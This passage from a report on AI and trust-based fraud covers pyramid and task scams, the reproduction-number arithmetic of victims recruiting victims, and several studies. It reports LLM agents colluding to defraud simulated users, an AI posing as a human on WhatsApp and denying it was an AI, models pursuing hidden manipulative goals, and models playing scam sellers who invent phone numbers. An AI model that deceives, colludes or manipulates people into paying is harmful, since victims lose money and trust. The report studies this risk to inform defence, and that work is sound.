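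In human schemes, the upline has a reason to do this coaching because it is paid for several levels of recruits. Antler's *Multilevel Marketing* shows in a mathematical model that a pyramid scam can last only if it rewards participants for their recruits' recruits as well as their own. The model describes how offers spread by word of mouth among people with crude beliefs about one another. An operator who used agents as coaches could therefore save on human mentors, but would still have to pay victims for more than one level of recruits for the scheme to spread by itself.

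An agent would be well suited to posing as a successful senior member in a scheme that exists only online. If the Amway allegations are accurate, many recruits joined to be mentored by someone rich but were mentored by someone else, so the promise attracted them even though the rich mentor was mostly an image. Real senior members can also mislead recruits. In April 2026, the FTC (2026) accused a high-level participant in two companies of recruiting with false earnings claims, when most of the recruits earned nothing. An agent would need an invented fortune and an excuse for never appearing in person. It would be much easier to expose in a company that holds conferences, where recruits expect to see senior members.

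The first approach to a friend or relative still depends on a real relationship. A new recruit can list everyone she knows, and an agent can draft a message to each of them, but a cousin agrees to hear about the business because the recruit is the one asking, and may notice if the invitation doesn't sound like her. Vouching for the scheme depends even more on the recruit, because she puts her reputation at risk.

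The most worrying arrangement is therefore an agent that coaches a real person and never speaks to that person's friends. Filters for fake accounts would not catch this, because the friends hear only from someone real. How much more a coached recruiter would bring in is unknown. If everyone in the scheme had the same help, they would also compete for the same friends, so the scheme would run out of recruits sooner, and the share of participants who lose money would be no smaller.

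### Task scams

Task scams are the closest existing hybrid of a pyramid scheme and an online scam run by strangers. Scammers message people offering well-paid online work, which turns out to be trivial tasks such as liking videos or rating products in an app. The app shows growing earnings, and the victim may receive a small real payment. The scammers then demand a deposit before they will release more tasks or the money already "earned". The demands grow until the victim stops paying. The FTC received about 5,000 reports of task scams in 2023 and about 20,000 in the first half of 2024.

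The small payment works like the early payouts in a Ponzi scheme, and the deposit resembles the fee for joining a pyramid. Victims who have paid several deposits are in much the same position as participants with a garage full of unsold products, because continuing seems the only way to get their money back. The scammers don't need a friend's recommendation at first, because being paid gives the victim a reason to trust them.

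In a June 2025 report on misuse of its models, OpenAI described one such operation, which it believed was probably based in Cambodia. The operators used ChatGPT to produce short recruitment messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The messages offered high pay for trivial tasks, such as liking social media posts, and encouraged recipients to recruit others. OpenAI called the stages of the scam the ping, the zing and the sting, which correspond closely to contact, trust-building and extraction.

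The model was a writing aid here, and it helped most clearly with language. Few scam centres are likely to have many workers who write both Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The encouragement to recruit could matter more if people acted on it, because someone who had just received a small payment could show it to friends as proof.

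## How scams spread from person to person

A task-scam victim who shows friends a small payout may bring in several of them or none. The average number of people each victim brings in, measured over thousands of victims, determines whether a fraud keeps spreading by itself or stops soon after the fraudster stops looking for targets. Epidemiologists analyze the spread of infections in the same way, and much of their arithmetic also applies to fraud.

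### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the number of people the average victim tells about the scheme multiplied by the share of them who join. If each victim tells eight people and one in ten joins, R is 0.8.

Suppose a fraudster persuades 100 people directly. These people are the seeds. With R at 0.8 they bring in 80 more, who bring in 64, who bring in about 51. Each round is smaller than the one before, so the chain dies out, but by then there are 500 victims. In general, S seeds lead to

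S + RS + R²S + … = S/(1 − R)

victims, as long as R is below 1. With R at 0.8 the total is 5S, and four victims in five never needed any persuading by the fraudster.

The fraudster could double the total to 1,000 by finding 200 seeds instead of 100, or by raising R from 0.8 to 0.9, which would only require each victim to tell nine people instead of eight. Such a small increase in R has this large an effect only when R is already close to 1, as the table shows.

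| R at the start | Victims from 100 seeds | Victims from 200 seeds | Victims from 100 seeds if R rises by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 222 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 | 222 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 1,000 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

When R is above 1, each round is larger than the last. With R at 1.2, 100 seeds lead to about 3,200 victims after ten rounds. Growth slows as members run out of people to tell. Once one in six potential members has joined, R has fallen from 1.2 to 1, and the rounds start to shrink.

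The formula leaves out time, which matters in fraud. Ten rounds take less than three months if each lasts a week, but almost six years if each lasts seven months, and a Ponzi scheme can easily collapse in less than six years.

For romance-baiting scams, R, the average number of new victims each victim brings in, is probably close to zero, because victims often hide the relationship and the scammer benefits from their silence. When a fraud relies on victims to recruit others, the victims have to talk about it, and some of the people they tell will recognize it as a fraud.

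### One friend or several

In the simplest epidemic models, a single contact can pass on the infection. News and jokes spread in much the same way, since people need to hear them only once. Sociologists call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, people act only after several others have confirmed that acting is a good idea, which is common when the action is risky or requires money or effort. Damon Centola and Michael Macy set out the distinction in 2007.

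A distant acquaintance can carry a rumour from one town to another, but will probably fail to start an investment craze there, because nobody else in the town backs up the story. An investment craze is a complex contagion, which spreads best inside tight groups, where one person's friends know each other and a newcomer to the idea soon hears it from three or four of them.

R is then no longer fixed. The first investor in a congregation may recruit nobody, while the tenth finds that most listeners have already heard good reports. A warning helps most when a group has only a few investors.

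Clicking a friend's link is close to simple contagion. Investing savings should in theory be closer to complex contagion, but one friend who has visibly made money might be enough confirmation. Records of real schemes give some idea of how often one friend is enough.

### Who recruited whom in WinCapita

WinCapita was a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008, and people could join only if an existing member invited them. Rantala (2016), in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, used more than 53,000 pages of police documents to work out who had recruited whom. The documents identify over 5,000 of WinCapita's more than 10,000 investors and contain detailed information on over 3,000 whom the police questioned individually after the scheme collapsed.

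One man, Hannu Kailajärvi, ran the scheme through a website and email. He told members the profits came from sports betting and, later, from currency trading. Investors who took money out received returns of several hundred percent over six months. Members could invite only people they knew personally, and the rules banned them from promoting the club on websites or through mass emails. An inviter, called a sponsor, received €200 in virtual funds for each recruit and 20% of the profits credited to that recruit.

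In Antler's model, a pyramid scam can last only if it rewards members for the people their recruits bring in. WinCapita gave its sponsors no such reward but lasted more than four years, probably because its members also expected huge returns on their own money.

Only a quarter of the investors recruited anybody. Those who did brought in 3.72 people on average, though the median was two and the most active sponsor brought in 120. Across all investors, the average was 0.93 recruits each. As in a pyramid scheme, this lifetime average would be just under one however fast the scheme grew, so it doesn't show that the reproduction number (R) was below 1.

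The pace of joining is a better guide to R. Of the investors in the police data, 43% joined in 2007 and another 26% in roughly the first two months of 2008, so the monthly rate more than tripled. R was probably well above 1 until close to the end. The data may exaggerate the late surge, because late joiners had no time to withdraw anything, and people who had lost money had the most reason to contact the police.

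WinCapita kept growing after a television journalist suggested in September 2007 that it might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors later told the police that the coverage had strengthened their faith in the club. Because the authorities took no visible action afterwards, these investors concluded that the authorities must have found the club legitimate.

A small number of people did most of the recruiting. Members who brought in at least ten others had, on average, more than twice the income of members who recruited nobody. Most of these recruiters met many people every day through their job or position. They included sales representatives, corporate managers and people active in religious communities. They also tended to be close to Kailajärvi in the chain of invitations. A well-connected person is likely to hear of a scheme early, because many people could pass it on, and can then tell many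 others.

To measure the effect, Rantala simulated a random network with the same share of sponsors and the same average number of recruits per sponsor, but without the few exceptionally active ones. WinCapita reached all its investors within 15 steps of Kailajärvi, while the random network took 161 steps on average. In a simple chain of recruitment, the expected size of the next round depends on the average number of recruits per member, however unevenly members share the recruiting. The random network averaged about one recruit per member in every round, so it barely grew, whereas WinCapita had its strongest recruiters near the start. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the effect of reaching well-connected people early than for the effect of uneven recruiting itself.

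Fast recruitment also funds the payouts that are the scheme's best advertisement. Rantala calculated that a scheme growing through the real network could have paid every investor 12.5% of their stake each round without running out of money, compared with 2.4% in the random network. Members could withdraw money after six months, and the typical sponsor had joined seven months before the recruit, so most sponsors already had profits to point to.

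### Richer, older and better-educated friends

The sponsor's standing affected how much recruits invested. *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (Rantala, 2017) compared people invited by the same sponsor, so differences in charm between sponsors could not explain the results. The median investor in the scheme put in 23% of a year's income. Recruits invested an extra 6% to 12% of a year's income if their sponsor earned more than they did, 5% to 8% if the sponsor was older, and about 6% if the sponsor was better educated. Recruits with a less educated sponsor invested about 13% of a year's income less than those whose sponsor had the same level of education.

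The income result held when Rantala left out everyone who had invested €3,000 or less. This tested whether a minimum stake had produced part of the result, because €3,000 is a larger share of a smaller salary. The effect was strongest where the sponsor earned only slightly more than the recruit. Recruits may have worried about falling behind someone they saw as an equal, or may have found a more successful friend more credible.

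Sponsors had also risked more of their own money. The median sponsor invested 31% of a year's income, compared with 20% for the median non-sponsor. Most sponsors were therefore probably sincere, which made their advice harder to resist. Rantala reports that members paid in €104 million and got back €89 million before the collapse. Finnish law then required members who had profited to hand over their gains.

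These results describe how much people invested after they had decided to join. The police files contain nothing about people who heard of WinCapita and declined, so they don't show whether a successful sponsor told 100 people and persuaded one in ten, or told 12 and persuaded almost all of them. Both cases give the same R, but an AI agent that helped sponsors persuade people would matter more in the first, and one that helped them reach more people would matter more in the second.

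### When friends protect and when they expose

WinCapita's investors might have been safer if their friends had known something about its finances. Two North American frauds suggest that the value of a friend's advice depends on whether the friend has any independent information.

Eron Mortgage, a Canadian company, raised over $240 million between 1993 and 1997 by pooling investors' money in mortgages. The British Columbia Securities Commission found that the company, its president and a vice president had committed fraud (*Securities Commission Finds Eron Investors Were Defrauded*, 1999). In 2005, criminologists sent a questionnaire to 1,765 of the investors. Of the 559 who replied, 331 named at least one person who had convinced them that Eron was legitimate.

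Friends, relatives and fellow investors were the only influence for 47% of this group. Another 19% named only people who worked for Eron, and 15% named only outside professionals, such as brokers or regulators. The remaining 19% named people from more than one of these categories. This is modest support for complex contagion. About a fifth had confirmation from different kinds of people, and others may have heard from several friends, but many seem to have needed only one kind of source, and perhaps only one person.

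Friends were the most common influence, but investors who relied on professionals made larger first investments relative to their income. After accounting for the size of that first investment, the researchers found no clear link between the source of the advice and how much people eventually lost. People who did more checks before investing put in more money and lost more.

That last result does not mean checking is dangerous. Eron had falsified property valuations and other documents, so looking at them could make an investor more confident without making the investment any safer. Only 7% of the group had asked the securities commission about the company. The survey also covered only people who had invested, so it left out anyone whose checks had put them off investing.

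Baker and Faulkner (2003), in *Diffusion of Fraud*, used company archives, interviews and a survey to study fraud at the Fountain Oil and Gas Company. The company began as a legitimate business and drifted into fraud, and the features that had helped it sell honest investments later helped it sell fraudulent ones. Baker and Faulkner found that ties to its owners and employees protected investors, especially those who also made their own checks. Investors who relied on trust without checking lost 25% more than those who also checked.

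An employee of a real oil company can know which wells are producing, while a fellow investor in Eron had mostly heard what Eron told everyone. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the cases, though two frauds are too few to be sure. When a scheme is fake from the beginning, a friend's recommendation adds a sense of obligation but almost no information.

Even a tie to an insider protects people only if the insider is honest. The researcher Yenkey found that corrupt brokers exploited the ties that had brought them clients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Clients who come through such ties ask fewer questions at the start and monitor the broker less later.

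### Messages from a friend's account

A criminal can also impersonate a friend without having to persuade that friend of anything. In an Indiana University experiment published in 2007, Tom Jagatic and colleagues collected public information about students' friendships from social networking sites. They then sent students emails that appeared to come from a friend and led to a page asking for their university password. About 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% when the email appeared to come from a stranger at the same university.

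The experiment is about two decades old, and its subjects were young people at one university who had probably never been warned about such messages. Typing in a password is also a much smaller step than investing savings. The experiment still shows how much less cautious a friend's name can make people when they have no particular reason to be suspicious.

A criminal who takes over a real account can message its owner's friends without having to fake the sender. If 300 of those friends have not yet received the message, R (the average number of further accounts stolen through each stolen account) reaches 1 when just one of them loses control of their own account. In practice, friend lists overlap, platforms lock stolen accounts and owners warn people, all of which lower R.

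Stealing accounts this way is simple contagion, and it can spread fast because nobody has to wait for a payout. Getting money from the owner's friends is harder, because a friend may ask a question that only the owner could answer, or just phone the owner. An AI agent could keep the conversation going longer than a fixed message can, but a call would expose it as surely as it would expose the cloned pastor.

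### A simulated network of colluding agents

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (*When AI Agents Collude Online*, 2025) tested whether AI agents would work together to defraud people on a social network. Every account on their simulated platform was run by a language model. In the main experiments, 100 agents played ordinary users, each with an age, a gender and a personality, and ten played fraudsters. All of them could post, comment and send private messages, and a recommendation system chose which posts each user saw. Ordinary users could also transfer money.

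The fraudsters started with posts covering 28 kinds of fraud, including fake investments, romance scams, bogus charities and lottery prizes, so the experiment is broader than trust-based fraud. The researchers told the fraudsters to get as many users as possible to send money and let them decide how, including whether to cooperate.

With the model DeepSeek-R1 playing the fraudsters, 41% of ordinary users sent money. When the researchers removed the fraudsters' private channel for sharing information and plans, the figure fell to 17%. The share of private conversations that ended in a payment fell from 60% to 35%.

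The agents cooperated much as human gangs do. In one example, a lead agent assigned others roles, such as relatives or officials. Accomplices commented on one another's posts, and several of them approached the same user in private. Two or more fraudsters approached 41% of users when DeepSeek-R1 ran the agents, but only 6% when DeepSeek-V3, a less successful model, did. A user who hears the same story from several accounts seems to have the independent confirmation that complex contagion requires.

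Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded its targets in 64% of private conversations, a slightly higher rate than DeepSeek-R1's. Yet only 17% of users lost money to it, a smaller share than lost money to DeepSeek-R1. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek-R1's greater public activity, which kept its posts in front of more people.

The 41% rate is also far from typical. Of the 17 model versions in the main comparison, 12 defrauded at most 6% of users. More capable models generally did more harm, but o4-mini, which had the highest general capability score, defrauded only 6%. All of these models are now old, and stronger ones could play both the fraudsters and the users.

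The share of users defrauded depended heavily on which model played them. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of users when a mid-sized model played them, 4% when a larger version of that model did, and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 also played the users. Such results can show that cooperation helps fraudsters against a given kind of victim, but not how many real people would pay. Simulated users have no rent to pay, no bank that might question a transfer, and no relatives who might distrust a new friend. The instructions also gave every user a short list of possible actions that included transferring money, which may have made it seem more normal than it is on a real platform.

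The simulations were also small. Each had 100 users, so one victim changes the result by a percentage point, and the results for DeepSeek-V3 vary from 11% to 15% in what appears to be the same basic setup. The difference between 17% and 41% is too large for variation of that size to explain, but it comes from one model tested against one kind of user.

The simulation is least informative about how scams spread from victim to victim. The researchers connected users at random, so the network had no families or congregations in which several friends might confirm a story. Victims had no payouts to show anybody, and a fraudster normally had to talk each one into paying, so almost all of them were seeds rather than people recruited by earlier victims.

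Ten fraudsters defrauded 12 users out of 100, 15 out of 200 and 7 out of 500. If the fraud had spread between users, a larger population should have led to more victims, at least given enough time. When the researchers increased both fraudsters and users tenfold, the number of victims rose from 18 to 165. Harm grew with the number of fraudsters, which is consistent with fraudsters having to deceive each victim themselves.

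Word of mouth worked against the fraudsters in the simulation. When the researchers encouraged all ordinary users to warn others about scams, the share who lost money fell from 15% to 2%, and encouraging half of them was almost as effective. Removing accounts that a monitoring model flagged as suspicious cut that share to 3%, while warning labels cut it only to 10%. Real people who have lost money are often too ashamed to warn anyone, so warnings could be much less effective outside a simulation.

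### More seeds or more recruits per victim

AI could increase fraud by producing more seeds or by raising R, and there is much better evidence for more seeds. Scam-compound insiders described models that automated first contact, and OpenAI found a task scam recruiting in six languages. In the simulation, agents that coordinated could turn more of their contacts into victims. All of this evidence suggests that AI increases fraud, but none of it measures how many more people have lost money because of automation.

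Most evidence about what raises R comes from schemes run by people. WinCapita grew because members had profits to show, sponsors earned commission and well-connected people joined early. Deason and colleagues likewise found that schemes that paid others to recruit raised more money. An operator can do all of this without a language model. Having an agent write the club's emails would have saved Kailajärvi some work, but it would not have given his members more friends to recruit.

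Whether more seeds or a higher R would do more harm depends on the type of fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, where hardly anyone recruits, tripling the seeds triples the number of victims, while a slightly higher R would change almost nothing. In a scheme where R is already 3, tripling the seeds only brings it to the same size one round sooner. A small rise in R makes the most difference to schemes where R is just below 1, which would otherwise have died out.

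Agents might raise R by providing confirmation that a real recruiter lacks. Suppose a woman tells her cousin about an investment that has paid her. He is interested but wants to hear from somebody else, so she invites him to a lively chat group of 40 investors, all of them agents. He trusts her because he has known her all his life, and the group makes her experience look common. The simulation did not test this combination of a trusted relative and a group of agents, because its victims had nothing to recommend. The cousin could check the group by asking her how many of the 40 members she has met.

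## Whether an AI agent can win exploitable trust

An AI agent can supply a scheme with more seeds only if strangers come to trust it enough to pay. Exploitable trust is harder to measure than friendliness because a researcher has to build a relationship, make a request, and know how people would have answered the same request from someone they had just met. No ethics board would let researchers take volunteers' savings, so every experiment replaces the fraud with something milder.

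### A week of chat with two partners

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound insiders, also ran the experiment that comes closest to a romance-baiting scam. They enrolled 32 people from a university community and its wider networks. Ten dropped out for lack of time or interest. The remaining 22 came from 12 countries, and most had degrees.

The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic. Nobody could call, send pictures or share links.

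Participants would soon have recognized a plain chatbot, because it answers instantly and at length, never writes first and doesn't keep track of the days. The researchers therefore gave the agent a memory of earlier days, a human pace and style, and the ability to restart a conversation that had gone quiet. It still made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, but participants readily accepted its apology for being forgetful. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now far out of date.

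On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, much as a scammer would introduce a fake investment platform. Participants also rated how much they agreed with statements about each partner, and the AI scored higher on every scale.

| Scale | What participants rated | Size of the AI's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.70 | 0.004 |
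| Connection | Whether the chats made them feel better or less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Whether they could trust the partner and share personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The size of the lead is the average difference in trust between the two partners, divided by how much that difference varied among participants. The paper labels these figures r, but its p-values are consistent only with this definition. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if people trusted both partners equally. An overall lead of 0.64 is substantial, but if the differences followed a bell curve, about a quarter of participants trusted the human at least as much as the AI.

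The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and connection. It was less certain in reliability, which probably matters more to someone deciding whether to hand over money. But with only 22 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in reliability.

The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but by the usual exact test for paired answers, that is true only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

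Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One called it "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say".

Some participants briefly suspected that they were talking to a machine. One found the replies so kind that they asked directly, and believed the agent's denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know they were deceived. But people with no useful clues would have been right only about half the time, so there were clues that participants had missed or explained away. A scam victim who became suspicious would find it harder to identify the AI, because they would have no human partner to compare it with.

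### What carries over to a real scam

Some flaws in this experiment affect the comparison between the AI and a person, while others affect any estimate of how many real targets would do what the agent asked.

The most obvious problem with the comparison is that the human partners were novices. Gressel and colleagues accept that scammers have months of practice and are desperate to succeed because they are threatened with violence. The AI's lead over scammers could therefore be smaller. But many scam workers are exhausted, unwilling and writing in a language they barely know, so some may be worse at winning trust than a university employee chatting in English. Most also have a chatbot to help them. The realistic comparison is between an AI agent and a worker who pastes messages into ChatGPT, which the experiment did not test.

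The apps were different too. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The researchers mention this in a footnote but don't discuss its effect. The AI's lead in compliance is overstated if participants had more use for a productivity app, and understated if they would have preferred a puzzle. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have shown whether this mattered. The difference between the apps could explain much of the six-person gap, though it is a less likely explanation for the higher trust scores.

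Several other features probably made both partners more successful than a stranger would be online:

- **Withdrawals.** People who tire of chatting to strangers are probably harder to befriend. If all ten who left had stayed and refused, compliance would have been about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. Real scammers lose bored targets too, so the original figures may be a fair guide to people who keep replying, but not to everybody who receives a first message.
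- **Required chat.** Gressel and colleagues reply that participants often wrote for longer than the 15 minutes. They accept that the experiment can't show whether an agent would hold anyone's attention in the first few exchanges, when many targets drop out.
- **The university's backing.** Participants had reason to assume that researchers had vetted both partners and wouldn't allow anything dangerous. Some may have seen the app as part of the study. A stranger who sends a text to the wrong number has no institution behind them.
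- **No money at stake.** An app costs nothing and is easy to delete. The researchers say themselves that their compliance rates don't predict financial losses.

The result could also be too low. Newer models write better, and Gressel and colleagues argue that their participants were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, so an agent that deceived them could be more dangerous to other people. Their argument assumes that familiarity with technology protects people from false friends, though it more obviously protects them from suspicious links.

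The study's short duration could have made the agent look better or worse at winning trust than it would be in a real scam. Real scams last for weeks or months, which gives an agent more time to win someone over but also more chances to contradict itself. The researchers reply that in a scam compound, the trust-building stage only has to produce enough trust for a senior colleague to take over. That makes a long-lasting persona less necessary, but the victim must still keep trusting the account after someone else starts writing.

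The experiment is good evidence that an agent can pass as a friendly human for a week, and that people may well like it more than they would a newly trained human. It is much weaker evidence of how many of them would send it money.

### Closeness and the AI label

The WhatsApp participants could have warmed to the agent because it listened, said things about itself or was always available. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) isolated one of these possibilities in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They had 492 university students in Germany spend about 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with a partner, a method that makes strangers feel close by getting them to reveal things about themselves.

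The students read either answers another person had written earlier or answers a language model had produced in the role of an invented student, with no live human partner in either case. They then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing from nine pictures of two circles, with the overlap increasing from one picture to the next.

Students who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to real people when the questions were emotional, such as one about their most treasured memory. They rated their closeness at an average of 4.5 out of 9 when the answers came from the AI and 3.9 when they came from real people. With small talk, the averages were 3.8 for the AI and 4.3 for real people, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both kinds of conversation, the scores were almost equal.

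The AI's emotional answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and students felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back with strangers, who may react badly or misuse what they learn, a risk that a model doesn't face. Scammers don't face it either. The people who wrote to Simon as Emily could invent memories and sorrows as freely as a language model can, so the AI's advantage may be much smaller over professional liars than over honest students.

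The researchers told another group of students that their partner was an AI, which was true for only about half of them. These students felt less close to their partners on average (3.7 compared with 4.2), and their answers were about 8% shorter. They still felt closer at the end than at the beginning. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms people "only when labelled as human", but the study doesn't firmly establish this, because the difference in the AI's lead between the two labels could be due to chance (p = 0.155).

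Hiding that an agent is an AI helps a fraudster, but it makes people feel only modestly closer to the agent, by about half a point on a nine-point scale. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt closer to an AI when it was warmer or more competent. Romance-baiting personas display both qualities, since they are affectionate and seem good with money.

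Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could transfer real money to their partner. They excluded the game from the analysis because 47.4% of participants transferred the maximum, leaving too little variation to compare the groups. Their published result is therefore about closeness. Because students so readily risked a small sum on someone they had known for a quarter of an hour, small sums are a poor test of exploitable trust.

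### Persuasion when people have to act

Recent persuasion experiments have much larger samples and often involve real decisions, but their conversations last minutes instead of days.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI's strongest opponents on political issues were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Even after 43 of them had practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, it stayed 4.1 points ahead.

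The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI had averaged 294 words in less than a second. An agent that poses as a friend on WhatsApp has to accept the same limits, because people don't send 300 words within a second. It would lose the advantage that beat the debaters, but it would still argue as well as some of the most practised people in the world, which very few workers in a scam compound can do.

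The same team then found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. This is the clearest evidence that AI can be better than paid professionals at persuading people to part with money. But the donors were giving to a famous charity and didn't have to trust the persuader with the money. A romance-baiting scammer has to make the victim trust an investment platform that nobody else has recommended.

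Changing people's opinions and getting them to act may also be quite different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions for seven minutes on average. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to focus on facts about the issue worked especially well for changing opinions. It was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

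The two studies could have missed a moderate correlation, because one compared 15 versions of the AI and the other only eight, which had fairly similar effects on signing. They also compared versions of the AI rather than individual people, so someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign than someone whose opinion didn't.

In the petition studies, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. This result may matter more for fraud, because a scammer with a similar tool would gain most from people who are already tempted by cryptocurrency but haven't bought any. Scam workers already look for receptive people in the contact stage.

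The persuader's manner may matter less than expected. All eight strategies in the petition study worked, and the best raised signing by 23.7 points. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people could give up to €10 to a wildlife charity after talking to its chatbot. They gave slightly more when the chatbot was pessimistic than when it was optimistic, but the difference was only marginally significant. If technique matters so little, a fraudster's harder problem is getting people to talk at all. In most of these experiments, the researchers paid people to do so.

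An experiment by Google DeepMind researchers more closely resembled an investment scam. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in the finance part believed they were testing an AI investment platform, and divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US version, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one of the funds, while others read cards that favored the same fund. Finally, participants could keep a small bonus, $1 in the US, or stake it on the strategy they had chosen.

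People who had talked to the AI were more likely to switch funds and to stake their bonus than people who had read the cards. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as fear or false promises, made no clear difference to either outcome compared with giving it the goal and telling it not to deceive anyone. In the study's public policy section, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. The model was not consistently more successful when it used these tactics more often.

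The participants knew they were dealing with an AI and had no personal relationship with it, yet some put in money because of what it wrote. However, a dollar just received for taking part is very easy to risk, and the platform had the researchers' credibility behind it. The results also differed between countries, most clearly between India and the other two, so a figure from one country may not apply elsewhere.

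### Whether a model will keep up the deception

A fraudster also needs a model that keeps lying when the other person objects. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study from the security company F-Secure, tested this with a much shorter scam. A seller on an online marketplace offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten recent models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with the same model playing buyers who ranged from credulous to guarded. No people took part, so the payment rates don't measure how many people would pay.

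Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost all of their conversations, and the buyer paid in advance in 61% of all 1,200 conversations. One model, Grok 4.7, refused every time. In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it had recognised a possible scam. The buyer lost money in 133 of these. Some models reasoned that the sale was honest because the seller intended to deliver the furniture, although there was no furniture.

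It is debatable how much of this was deception, because the instructions didn't say that the delivery would never happen, and honest sellers sometimes charge for delivery too. The deception was clearer when some models invented details such as a full name or phone number for the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a real person who could be found again. Two models gave an invented phone number in a total of 24 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time.

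The buyer couldn't call the number because the chat was the only channel. A human buyer could call it and would find out at once that it was invented, so an invented number works only on someone who accepts it as proof without calling.

Other models were of little use to a scammer when the buyer was guarded. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 each agreed to payment on delivery in at least 26 of 30 conversations, which would have earned the scammer nothing. A romance-baiting scam gives a model far less to object to, because most messages in the trust-building stage are friendly conversation and a human can take over before anybody mentions a payment. In the WhatsApp experiment, the models kept up a false identity for a week, and their only request was to install an app.

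### Liking, trust and compliance

Liking is a feeling about someone, trust is an expectation about what they will do, and compliance is doing what they ask. The three often increase together, but evidence of one doesn't establish the others. Most people have a friend they like but would never lend money to, and some people, like Jean, send money to someone they half know is fake.

The WhatsApp experiment is the only one of these studies that set out to measure liking, trust and compliance over a relationship lasting days. The German study measured liking, and the donation, petition and investment experiments measured compliance where there was little or no relationship. In the WhatsApp experiment, all three measures favoured the AI, most clearly liking and the emotional side of trust. These results are averages, so they do not establish that the participants who trusted the agent most were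 the ones who installed its app. Some may have installed it because they wanted a productivity app, or out of politeness.

Exploitable trust is a narrower idea than any of these because it involves a comparison. If a share c of people agree to a request after a relationship, and a share s would have agreed to it from a stranger, the relationship accounts for c − s. For the AI's app, c was 46%, but nobody measured s. The week of conversation accounts for 41 percentage points if 5% of participants would have installed the app for a stranger, but only 6 points if 40% would have.

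A week of friendly chat is unlikely to make people less willing to do someone a favour, so a stranger would probably have persuaded no more than the 18% of participants whom the human partner persuaded. On that reasoning, the AI's week of chat raised the share persuaded by at least 28 percentage points. This holds only if the two apps were equally appealing, and with 22 participants the true figure could be much lower or higher.

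The comparison with a stranger matters less as the request grows. Almost nobody would send a stranger $10,000, so s, the share of people who would comply with a stranger, is close to zero, and nearly every payment of that size to an online friend reflects exploitable trust. When the request involves only an app or a dollar, s may be large and the relationship may add very little. Researchers therefore cannot ethically make the requests that would reveal exploitable trust most clearly.

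Researchers could still get closer to the conditions of real fraud than they have. They could give each participant $100 to keep and have a partner ask to borrow it, on the first day for half of the participants and on the last day for the rest. Human and AI partners would make the same request, and the researchers would return the money afterwards. The difference in lending between the first day and the last would measure what the relationship had added. Most people would notice losing $100, although it is far less than Alice Lin's $720,000.

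## What an automated scam costs to run

When a target leaves a conversation with an AI agent without sending money, the fraudster loses only what the conversation cost. The lower that cost and the more the remaining victims lose, the more targets can leave before the scam loses money.

### The break-even point

A target is worth pursuing if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the target pays, L is the amount they would lose and c is the cost of the conversation.

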